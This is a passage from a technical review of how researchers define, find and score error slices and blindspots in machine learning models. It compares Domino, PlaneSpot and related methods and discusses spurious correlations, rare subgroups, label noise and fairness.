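Plumb and colleagues give an abstract version of this example. Two independent features, X and Y, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model errs whenever X = 1 or Y = 1. The errors can be split into {X = 1} and {X = 0, Y = 1}, or equally well into {Y = 1} and {X = 1, Y = 0}. In the photographs, X = 1 means night and Y = 1 means rain.

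The ambiguity matters when researchers score a discovery algorithm against a list of true blindspots. Plumb and colleagues count a returned group towards a true blindspot only if enough of the group's members belong to that blindspot. Together, the groups that count must also cover enough of the blindspot.

Suppose the official list of blindspots has night and rainy days, and an algorithm returns rain and dry nights. Half of the rain photographs belong to the night blindspot and half to the rainy-day one, so the rain group matches neither and does not count. The dry-night group counts because it lies entirely inside the night blindspot, but it covers only half of that blindspot and none of the rainy days. The algorithm therefore scores zero out of two, although its two groups together contain every error and nothing else.

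Most people would probably describe the model's problem as "night" and "rain", two groups that overlap on rainy nights. An algorithm that returned these groups would score one out of two, because the night group matches exactly but the rain group still does not count as a match.

These scores assume complete overlap, which Plumb and colleagues require in the abstract example. In their experiments, they required only 80% for artificial images and 50% for photographs. At 50%, the rain group would just qualify for both blindspots, and the algorithm that scored zero would score two out of two.

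Plumb and colleagues avoided such cases in their artificial images by making sure that any two blindspots had different values for at least two of the same features. Rainy nights and dry days would be an acceptable pair, because they differ in both weather and time of day, but nights and rainy days would not. The rule makes the set of blindspots less varied, because each new one has to fit around the existing ones. It also works only when researchers choose the blindspots themselves. In a model trained on ordinary photographs, the failing groups may well border on one another.

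The same choice would arise with Barlow's decision trees. Night and rain carry equal information about the errors in the example, so a tree could split on either first. It would separate night from rainy days if it split on night first, or rain from dry nights if it split on rain first.

### When one group becomes two

Researchers can also disagree about how finely to divide a group. Konforti and colleagues use blond men as one of their known error slices, in a model that classifies celebrity photographs as male or female. They point out that this slice may hide narrower groups with separate problems, such as young men and men with rosy cheeks.

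They therefore reward homogeneous slices, whose members nearly all come from the same known group, rather than complete ones, which keep the known group together. Suppose the model misclassifies 100 blond men. One algorithm puts them all in one slice with 25 other people, so 80% of the slice is blond men. A second algorithm returns two slices, each containing 50 blond men and nobody else. The second algorithm scores higher on homogeneity, 100% against 80%, but lower on completeness.

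Konforti and colleagues argue that smaller, purer slices make repairs easier to target, which seems reasonable if the narrower groups fail for different reasons. But they acknowledge that their measure may favour many small slices. For example, a slice of ten blond men would be perfectly homogeneous even if the other 90 were scattered across other slices. As a partial safeguard, their method ranks very small slices lower when suggesting which to inspect.

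Konforti and colleagues report that on the bird photographs, with one of two ways of training the model, 83% of the ten most typical images in CB-SLICE's best-matching slices came from the right known group, as did 76% of all images in those slices. For Domino, the figures were 62% and 24%. The researchers suggest that CB-SLICE has an advantage because it forms slices only from errors. But the model's accuracy inside every slice is therefore zero, so one cannot tell from them how often the model fails on blond men in general.

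The scoring systems of Plumb and colleagues and Konforti and colleagues both allow an algorithm to split a group, but only the first requires the pieces to cover the original group. Plumb and colleagues give an algorithm credit for finding "zebras" if it returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people", because a user could combine the two.

### Object detection

*GH-ESD*, by researchers at Apple, examines individual objects and regions rather than whole images, much as Gannamaneni and colleagues examine individual pedestrians. A failure can be an object the detector missed, an object it reported where there was none, or an outline in the wrong place.

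A language model first proposes situations that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on descriptions of the images. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because the error rate showed no consistent trend.

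This changes the definition of an error slice from a gap to a trend. The two usually occur together, but a group on which the detector performed equally badly throughout might have a large gap and no clear trend.

Detection still needs labels, and the researchers needed more than usual to evaluate the method. They pooled the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model (which outlines objects pixel by pixel) on over 12,000 images. Three experts defined 42 error slices, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The team then replaced every prediction outside those slices with the correct answer. The benchmark therefore contains only the failure modes the experts chose, and an algorithm gets no credit for finding one they overlooked.

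On the detection half, GH-ESD returned 102 slices and a rival method, HiBug2, returned 3,666. HiBug2 combines tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded", usually three at a time. A language model classified 74% of GH-ESD's slices and 36% of HiBug2's as related to a known slice. It also judged that GH-ESD had found 90% of the 21 known slices and HiBug2 71%. GH-ESD therefore returned about four relevant slices for each known slice it found, and HiBug2 almost 90, so neither total is a count of distinct problems. One weakness of the comparison is that the same language model had generated GH-ESD's descriptions.

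One of the slices, bicycles partly hidden by a person, was useful for repair. When the researchers retrained a detector with more weight on these images, its average precision (a standard detection score) on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

*GH-ESD* also uses the term in the other sense. It breaks its results down "by failure mode" into false positives and false negatives. An engineer would recognise these as failure modes because they describe what the detector does wrong, whatever the scene.

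### Image generation

A model that generates images from text has no single correct output for each input, so researchers can't simply compare its images with labels. In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built their own prompts by combining 758 things, such as "dog" or "screwdriver", with 437 attributes, such as "wooden" or "jumping". They generated 25 images for each prompt, and a model that can interpret images answered multiple-choice questions about what each one showed. They counted a prompt as an error slice if fewer than 80% of the answers matched it.

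Under this definition, each slice is a prompt on which the model falls short of a fixed standard, regardless of how it does on other prompts.

The search starts with single words and adds up to two attributes. If a prompt fails, the search skips all longer versions of it, so a model that can't draw a dog is never tested on a jumping dog. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 single words, and SDXL Turbo failed on 91. Because SDXL Turbo passed more of the short prompts, the search tried more than twice as many prompts on it, and Chen and colleagues found 439,942 error slices in SDXL Turbo, compared with 247,430 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They warn readers not to compare these totals.

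The shares of prompts that failed, 56% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 42% for SDXL Turbo, aren't general failure rates either, because they leave out the longer prompts that the search skipped. Chen and colleagues assume that nearly all of the skipped prompts would have failed too.

Some of the slices may also be false alarms. People agreed with the automatic judge on 96% of the things but only about 85% of the attributes. Chance could also produce false alarms, since a model that draws a screwdriver correctly 85% of the time would fall below 80% in about one in six batches of 25 images. Chen and colleagues found that generating more images changed the success rates by less than 0.6 points on average, but a prompt near the threshold could still fall on either side.

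Many of their examples specify both an input and a behaviour. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when the prompt asked for a paper helicopter. A newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, although it could draw a purple tomato.

### Language models and agents

Language models do many kinds of task, and each needs its own measure of success. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repair software. An agent receives a description of a problem and the program's code, then explores the code, edits it and submits a patch. Many patches could solve the same problem, so the researchers run a set of tests on the patch and count it as a success only if it passes all of them.

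One method forms slices from an agent's logs, using measures such as how much the agent jumps between stages like exploring, editing and testing. A search algorithm then looks for groups of problems on which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. These slices are groups of inputs, but they are defined by the agent's behaviour, so a developer can't tell which slice a new problem belongs to from its description alone and has to run the agent first.

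Muse and colleagues use the slices to decide what to retest after someone changes the prompt or the underlying model. They rerun a few problems from each slice and rank the slices by how likely the change is to have worsened performance on them. Testing in this order found affected slices earlier than testing in a random order.

| Source | What can fail | What decides whether it failed | What unites a slice |
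|---|---|---|---|
| *GH-ESD* | An object or region in an image | Boxes and outlines checked by people | A written description |
| Chen and colleagues | A prompt, judged on 25 images | Another model's answers to multiple-choice questions | The words of the prompt |
| Muse and colleagues | An attempt to repair a program | Tests that the patch must pass | Similar behaviour and similar success |

Other work on language models does not define failure modes as groups of inputs. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists 15 failure modes of applications built on language models. Most are behaviours, as in engineering, but the paper sorts them by where they arise. Reasoning failures, such as hallucinations and contradictions, occur inside the model even when the prompt is correct. Input and context failures come from fragile prompts. System and operational failures, such as an incorrect call to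 an external tool, occur after the model has produced its text.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents AdaMAST, a method that builds a separate list of failure modes for each system from records of what its agents did. It sorts the failures by whether they require repairs to the software around the agents, a change to one agent's role, or more knowledge about the task.

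The paper avoids the word "infer" for this process because it would suggest a hidden "ground-truth taxonomy" that the method could recover. Plumb and colleagues could score algorithms against true blindspots because they had planted the blindspots themselves. With agents, two lists of different lengths might describe the same failures equally well, as "night and rainy days" and "rain and dry nights" do for the photographs.

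## Spurious correlation, rare subgroup, label noise and bias: names for causes and harms

A "blindspot" or "error slice" is a group of inputs on which a model does badly. "Spurious correlation", "rare subgroup" and "label noise" are names for causes of the poor performance, and "bias" often implies that the failure also wrongs someone. Two performance gaps of the same size may have different causes, and a fix for one cause may do nothing for another.

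### Three causes in the training data

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models whose error slices had known causes. They surveyed documented failures and sorted them by cause into rare, correlation and noisy label slices. Of the 13 cases they list, seven are correlation slices, five are rare slices and one is a noisy label slice.

A rare slice is a kind of input with so few training examples that it has little influence on the average loss, which ordinary training minimises. If a subclass makes up 1% of the training data and has a loss of 1.0, halving that loss lowers the average by only 0.005. The survey includes a case from speech recognition, in which Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found large differences in performance between white and African American speakers and traced them to the make-up of the training recordings.

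A correlation slice arises when the label is correlated with another feature and the model relies on that feature. Dermatologists often mark suspicious lesions with violet ink, so photographs of melanomas show ink more often than photographs of harmless lesions. According to a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues, melanoma detectors often rely on the ink and do worse on lesions without it.

In a noisy label slice, the training labels are wrong more often than elsewhere, so the model learns wrong answers for that group. For example, annotators from one country might mislabel another country's street signs. Fries and colleagues used simple programs instead of doctors to label heart scans for a valve malformation, and Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that such programs can miss whole kinds of cases. This is weaker evidence than the documented cases for other slices, because the failure is likely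 but was not measured.

The three types in Domino's benchmark don't cover every cause. There is no separate type for features that are hard to see, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had also listed.

### One cause, two error slices

Suppose a test set has 500 melanomas and 500 harmless lesions. Ink appears on 90% of the melanomas and 10% of the harmless lesions, and a model predicts melanoma whenever it detects ink.

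| | Ink | No ink |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 450, all correct | 50, all wrong |
| Harmless lesion | 50, all wrong | 450, all correct |

The presence of ink agrees with the diagnosis in 900 of the 1,000 cases, so the model is right on those 900 and wrong on the other 100. The errors are melanomas without ink, which the model misses, and harmless lesions with ink, which cause false alarms. Eyuboglu and colleagues define the correlation slice as all inputs on which the feature and the label disagree, which puts both groups in one slice, while a researcher who looks for slices within each class would report two slices.

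The model is 90% accurate on lesions with ink and on lesions without it, and 90% accurate on each diagnosis. The gap appears only when a developer divides the data by both ink and diagnosis.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites image models that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Real models usually combine a misleading feature with relevant ones, so their accuracy on the two groups is low rather than zero.

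If every melanoma had ink and no harmless lesion did, the model would score 100% and the test set would contain no error slice, even though the model would have learned nothing about skin.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The perfect score shows why a spurious correlation is different from the errors it may cause. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious if it connects the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it. This definition doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation, so even a perfect one can be spurious.

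A feature's relevance depends on the task. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is irrelevant because the model is supposed to recognise the bird. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's plumage would be the spurious feature. So although an algorithm can find the correlation, a person has to decide whether it is spurious.

The survey distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world. Water birds, for example, spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the photographs of water birds carry a photographer's signature. Collecting photographs from many more photographers would probably remove the correlation with the signature, but not the one with water.

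A shortcut is a property of the model. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. The network could have solved this task by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or location. It learned to use location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions.

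No test with the original arrangement could have distinguished the three rules. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data that differ systematically from the training data. They describe a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. X-rays from new hospitals are an error slice that nobody could have found in a test set from the original hospitals.

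According to the 2024 survey, models tend to rely on a spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the relevant features, or when the relevant features are noisier. Both conditions probably apply to the melanoma detectors, because violet ink is much easier to see than the signs of a melanoma.

### One slice, several causes

An error slice can also have more than one cause. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. A model may fail on this group because the background is misleading, because the training set contains few examples of it, or for both reasons. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies the dataset as having a spurious correlation, a shortage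 of some attributes and a shortage of one class.

Adding photographs of water birds on land wouldn't show whether the errors came from the group's rarity or from the spurious correlation between water birds and water, because it would reduce both. Removing half the images from every group would be more informative, since it would make examples scarcer without changing the correlation.

Collapsed lungs without a chest drain are a similar case, because they are both less common than those with a drain and harder to see. In another case, de Vries and colleagues showed in 2019 that public object recognition systems often fail on household items from low-income communities and non-Western countries. Eyuboglu and colleagues count these items as a rare slice but attribute the failure to their different surroundings and appearance, so the model's reliance on familiar surroundings may contribute as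 much as the number of examples.

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use an invented example to show why the cause of a harm matters. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model lacked data on women, so it improves when she adds records of women who had heart attacks. Her colleague's model predicts which job applicants are suitable, and it rarely selects women. He also adds data on women, but this changes nothing because the problem is in the labels, which are ratings by people who judged women less favourably.

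### Subpopulation shift

Subpopulation shift is a change in how common different groups are between training and use. The photograph classifier is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 60% of night ones, so it scored 88% when 80% of the photographs were taken in the daytime. If only half are daytime photographs, its overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

The model has not changed, and the gap between day and night is still 35 points. If the photographs within each group stay the same, a classifier with 88% accuracy on both groups would still score 88% after the shift, so a fall in average accuracy is a sign that there was already a gap.

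Yang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for several kinds of imbalance in the training data that can cause the gap in the first place. They distinguish four types:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute goes together with the label in training but not in the test data.
- In attribute imbalance, some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
- In class imbalance, some labels are much rarer than others in training.
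- Attribute generalisation is the problem of handling attributes that never occur in training.

They explain the types with a version of Bayes' theorem, which describes how evidence changes a probability:

probability of a label given the image = (evidence from the core features) × (attribute factor) × (how common the label is)

The core features are those that determine the label, such as the shape of a bird. Among images with the same core features, the attribute factor is how often the attribute occurs with that label, divided by how often it occurs overall. Suppose a bird's shape leaves it equally likely to be a water bird or a land bird, and that in training, 95% of such water birds and 5% of such land birds appear over water. Water then appears in half of these images, so the factor for "water bird" is 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, and a water background raises the probability of that label from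 50% to 95%. If the test photographs have random backgrounds, the factor should be 1 and the probability should stay at 50%, so a model that learned the training pattern would be far too confident in giving 95% to a bird over water.

This definition of a spurious correlation is narrower than the one in the 2024 survey, because it requires the correlation to disappear in the test data. It also differs from Domino's setup, in which training and test data come from the same distribution. Eyuboglu and colleagues would say the melanoma detector has a correlation slice even if every clinic used ink the same way. Yang and colleagues would call the correlation spurious only if the test photographs came from clinics that used ink differently.

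How well a repair works depends partly on the type of problem. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Without information about attributes, the methods consistently improved accuracy on the worst group for spurious correlations and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance and reduced that accuracy for attributes missing from training.

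A method called DFR trains a network normally, then uses balanced data to retrain only the last layer, which turns the network's representation into an answer. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 69.1% to 89.0%. On Living17, where the test images show subclasses that the model has never seen, accuracy fell from 27.7% to 26.3%. The representation of a bird over a background unusual for its class probably already contains what the model needs, so a better last layer can use it. Rebalancing the training data can't supply the features of a subclass missing from that data.

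### Worst-group accuracy and training with known groups

Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group in a fixed list. For the photograph classifier, it is 60%. The classifier's overall accuracy is therefore at least 60% on any mix of day and night photographs, but it could be lower on groups missing from the list, such as photographs taken in fog.

Worst-group accuracy is a level of performance, not a gap. A model that is 60% accurate on every group has a worst-group accuracy of 60% but no systematic error on any of them. Worst-group accuracies are also hard to compare unless they use the same groups, because dividing a group further can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

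GEORGE estimates the groups by clustering, but Sagawa and colleagues assume that developers know the group of every training example. They form the groups by combining the label with a suspect attribute. For example, two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contain words such as "never", so the attribute is whether such a word is present, which splits the three labels into six groups. The model doesn't receive the group when it is in use.

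Sagawa and colleagues trained models with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group and was later used in GEORGE. At first it barely helped on two of the three tasks. A large network can fit nearly every training example, including the 56 water birds on land, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and group DRO has little left to reduce. The network may still do badly on new examples from a small group.

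The solution was to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for instance by ending training early. The table compares ordinary training, continued until the network fits the data, with group DRO stopped early.

| Task | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
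| CelebA, hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Early stopping is not enough by itself. With ordinary training, it reduced accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds to 6.7%, because when a network can't fit every example, training improves average accuracy by fitting the common groups rather than the rare one. Group DRO instead improves accuracy on the worst group, but lowers average accuracy by one to four points in these three tasks.

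Labels for the groups are expensive, but Yang and colleagues found that developers can sometimes choose which version of a model to keep without them. On six datasets, the version with the best overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy 15 points lower on average than the best possible choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels, reduced that gap to 1.8 points.

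They also warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. On some datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision (the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct) on the class where precision was worst. In medicine, a model might find more of the sick patients in a neglected group but also raise more false alarms.

### What bias and fairness add

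Researchers who look for error slices usually accept any coherent group, whether darker-skinned women or blurred photographs. Fairness researchers choose groups for moral or legal reasons, usually before measuring anything, so they don't need an algorithm to discover the groups or a test of whether the groups are coherent.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, grouping the faces by gender and by skin type on a dermatologist-approved scale. According to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the systems were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates above 30% on darker-skinned women. Researchers call such a failure intersectional because it affects people who belong to two groups at once. Results for all women or all darker-skinned people would understate it.

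Buolamwini and Gebru also examined two face datasets that researchers used as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. If half of the darker-skinned people in Adience were women, these women would make up about 7% of the dataset, and a 30% error rate among them would add only about two points to the overall error.

Eyuboglu and colleagues list the case as a rare slice and attribute the failure to the make-up of such datasets. But the two percentages describe evaluation datasets, not the data the companies trained on, so they are better evidence of how the gap could go unnoticed than of what caused it.

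*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that the companies had updated their systems after the audit and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. However, *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) found that all five face recognition systems it tested, three of them commercial, were less accurate at predicting gender for women than for men from the same region. For photographs of cricketers from the Global North, the gap ranged from nearly 3 percentage points for Microsoft's system to nearly 10 for Face++. These figures come from different photographs than those used in the 2018 audit, so they can't show how much the systems have improved since then.

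The mathematics can be the same with or without a moral claim. Yang and colleagues note that maximising performance on the worst group is identical to the goal called minimax fairness if the groups are demographic. The reason for choosing the groups differs, as does the judgement of how much a gap matters. For example, a five-point gap between two ethnic groups might be illegal in a hiring system.

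Fairness also covers harms that performance gaps don't measure. Suresh and Guttag distinguish allocative harm, in which people lose an opportunity or a resource, from representational harm, in which a system stigmatises or stereotypes them. Their example of representational harm involves word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Embeddings built from large amounts of text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Even if they reflect the text accurately, they may reinforce the stereotype in any program that uses them.

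### Attempts to put the causes in order

Suresh and Guttag sort the causes by the stage of development at which they arise. They chose this approach because "the data are biased" can mean many things and does not tell a developer what to repair. Three of their seven sources of harm concern the origin of the data:

- Historical bias is present in the world itself, so it remains even if developers sample and measure everything perfectly. The stereotypes in word embeddings are an example.
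- Representation bias occurs when the data include too little of some group. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States, and only 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do worse on photographs of bridegrooms from Pakistan or India.
- Measurement bias occurs when a recorded feature or label is a poor substitute for what it should measure. A medical record may contain a diagnosis, which is not the same as having the disease if doctors overlook it more often in some groups.

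Representation bias can arise even in a random sample. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults a medical study covers, a random sample will contain few of them. Measurement bias can also distort the test labels, in which case a search for error slices may miss it, as with the model trained on a company's past promotions.

The table shows how the categories overlap with those of Eyuboglu and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. A dash means the classification has no direct equivalent among the categories described here.

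| Cause | Eyuboglu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature goes together with the label | Correlation slice | Spurious correlation | – |
| A group has few training examples | Rare slice | Attribute imbalance | Representation bias |
| A group has no training examples | – | Attribute generalisation | Representation bias |
| A whole class has few training examples | – | Class imbalance | – |
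| Labels are less accurate for one group | Noisy label slice | – | Measurement bias |

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* tries to unify the vocabulary around one of these causes. It compares seven earlier surveys. Most cover a single area, such as medical images or language, and nearly all use a single term. The paper treats "Clever Hans behaviour" as another name for relying on a shortcut, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces.

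The survey recommends reserving "confounder" for its meaning in causal inference, a common cause that makes two things correlated. A bird's characteristics influence where it lives and determine whether it counts as a water bird, so they are the confounder behind the correlation between the background and the label. Many machine learning papers instead call the background itself the confounder.

"Bias" is harder to define. The survey describes it only informally, as a model's tendency toward factors that are often irrelevant or undesired, and notes that several papers use "dataset bias" to mean a spurious correlation. It considers historical bias technically close to a correlation that exists in the world, even if people object to the two for different reasons. Methods against shortcuts may therefore also reduce bias, and vice versa.

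The main disagreement is over how spurious correlation relates to distribution shift. Yang and colleagues classify spurious correlation as a type of subpopulation shift. The 2024 survey treats a shift as an event that can expose a shortcut, because the misleading feature changes or disappears. Adhikarla and colleagues list spurious correlations, subpopulation shift, and subgroup bias or label noise side by side as problems that lead to hidden stratification.

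Papers agree more about the causes of the errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues attribute hidden stratification and fairness-related bias to spurious correlations and under-represented groups, which Eyuboglu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also treat as separate causes. In all three accounts, both are properties of the data that can make a model do worse on a group. Finding such a property is a reason to test the model on that group, but only the test can show whether the model has a systematic error there.

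## What the differing definitions do to comparisons between papers

Domino, the slice discovery method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has at least five published success rates, ranging from 36% to 73%. The measurements differ in the images and models used, in how the researchers knew where the models failed, and in what they counted as a success. COCO and OpenImages in the table are large public collections of photographs with labelled objects.

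| Evaluation of Domino | What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eyuboglu and colleagues, photographs and medical data | Domino identifies a planted slice precisely enough | 36% |
| Plumb and colleagues, artificial images | Returned groups are at least 80% pure and cover 80% of a planted blindspot | 64% |
| Plumb and colleagues, COCO | Returned groups are at least 50% pure and cover 50% of a planted blindspot | 38% |
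| Plumb and colleagues, OpenImages | Returned groups are at least 50% pure and cover 30% of a planted blindspot | 57% |
| Johnson and colleagues, COCO | A person's description of a returned slice fits a group on which the model really does badly | 73% |

### Precision, coverage and false discoveries

Eyuboglu and colleagues measure precision-at-10. A method ranks the images in each group by how strongly they belong to it, and the score depends only on the first ten:

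precision-at-10 = (images among the first ten that belong to the true slice) ÷ 10

If the method returns several groups, the one that best matches the true slice counts.

Plumb and colleagues look at whole groups. Their first measure is the precision of a single returned group:

blindspot precision = (images in the group that belong to the true blindspot) ÷ (images in the group)

If this reaches a chosen threshold, the group "belongs to" the blindspot. The second measure pools all the groups that belong to it:

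blindspot recall = (images of the true blindspot that appear in at least one of these groups) ÷ (images in the true blindspot)

The method has found the blindspot if the recall reaches a second threshold. Two further measures summarise the results for a model:

discovery rate = (true blindspots found) ÷ (true blindspots)

false discovery rate = (returned groups that belong to no true blindspot) ÷ (returned groups)

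Suppose a true slice has 200 images, and a method returns a group of 100, 90 of which belong to the slice. The group's precision is 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 and its recall is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45. The group passes a precision test at 0.8, but it covers too little of the slice to count as finding it under the thresholds for artificial images (0.8) and COCO (0.5). It does count under the threshold for OpenImages (0.3).

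Precision-at-10 could be anything from 0 to 1 for this group, depending on where the ten wrong images rank.

If the method also returned a second group, with 75 more images from the slice and 5 others, the two groups would together cover 165 of the 200 images, or 82.5%, and the slice would count as found even at the strictest threshold. Ten good examples may be enough to recognise the theme of a slice, but estimating its size or using it for retraining requires good coverage.

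Calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's blindspots, because a group missing from an incomplete list may still be a real weakness. Plumb and colleagues could therefore calculate it only for artificial images. They also counted only as many of the top-ranked groups as were needed to reach the discovery rate, and left out models in which the method found nothing, so a false discovery rate of 2% doesn't mean that 98% of the groups the method returned were useful.

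### How Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot search

In the first of its three steps, Domino converts each input into a representation, using a network trained on inputs of that kind paired with text. For photographs, this network is CLIP. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained networks on the X-rays or recordings and the doctors' reports that came with them.

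The second step sorts the data into 25 clusters with a mixture model, a statistical model that treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Each cluster has a typical position in the representation, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. An image fits a cluster well if this product is high:

fit = (size of cluster) × (closeness to its position) × (share of its images with the same label)^γ × (share with the same prediction)^γ

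The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions matter. If 90% of the images in one cluster and 50% in another have the same prediction as a new image, that factor favors the first cluster by 1.8 to 1. With the usual setting of γ = 10, this becomes 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1. A high γ produces clusters with many errors of one kind, but they may be less coherent. Domino returns the clusters in which the predictions differ most from the correct labels.

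In the third step, Domino chooses a phrase to describe each slice. It takes the average position of the images in the slice, subtracts the average for their class so that the phrase won't just name the class, and picks the closest match from thousands of candidates. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports that Domino found two slices of cars that a standard classifier performed poorly on: photographs taken from inside a car and photographs of racing cars. In the benchmark, the name of the planted slice ranked first in about 35% of cases.

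Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, looks for one region of high loss at a time and ignores the rest of the data. It treats a bicycle the model missed and one it reported by mistake alike if they have the same loss. Domino usually puts them in different groups because it uses the correct label and the prediction as separate inputs.

PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, processes one class at a time. It reduces the classifier's representation of each image to two numbers, keeping similar images close together, and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate. It then clusters the resulting points and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 40 errors scores 0.8 × 40 = 32 and ranks above a cluster of 400 images with 100 errors, which scores 0.25 × 100 = 25.

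When Plumb and colleagues compressed to 16 dimensions instead of two, the discovery rate on artificial images fell from 0.85 to 0.53. In a separate, smaller test, removing the confidence coordinate lowered it from 0.95 to 0.57.

### Domino's benchmark

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 models with planted slices: 984 for photographs, 221 for chest X-rays and 30 for brain recordings. They changed the training data to create rare slices, correlation slices or noisy label slices, and kept a model only if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 points more than earlier methods. Their formal definition of success requires precision above a threshold, but they don't give the threshold they used for the 36% figure.

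The result also depends on the mix of slice types. Of the 1,235 planted slices, a reported 706 (57%) were correlation slices, 26% had noisy labels and 16% were rare. On correlation slices in photographs, Domino's clustering did worse than a much simpler method, which sorts the images by correct label and prediction, giving four groups when there are two classes. The simpler method works because a model that relies on a misleading feature makes most of its errors where the feature is misleading. In the melanoma example, the missed melanomas are mostly those without ink, so the group of missed melanomas is close to the true slice.

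On rare slices and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's clustering had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64 when all the methods used the same representation. This was about twice that of the next-best method, GEORGE. A benchmark with fewer correlation slices would therefore have made Domino's clustering look better compared with the simple method.

A trained model can have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models by drawing their predictions at random. For photographs, the simulated models had a sensitivity and specificity of 40% inside the planted slice and 75% outside it, with no pattern to the remaining errors. Methods often scored higher on these models, so precision on simulated models shouldn't be compared with precision on trained ones.

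### The same methods on SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues addressed the problem of unplanted weaknesses with SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images simple enough that the researchers could list every feature that varies. The images contain squares, rectangles, circles or text, and the classifier has to decide whether there is a square. The researchers planted each blindspot by giving every training image in it the wrong label. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them.

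They tested four methods on 100 such models, each with one to three blindspots. The methods received only images with squares and could return up to ten groups. For COCO, they trained models to recognise animals, vehicles or furniture, and planted blindspots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". For OpenImages, the models separated birds from other animals, and the planted blindspots were kinds of birds.

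| Method | Artificial images, discovery rate | Artificial images, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

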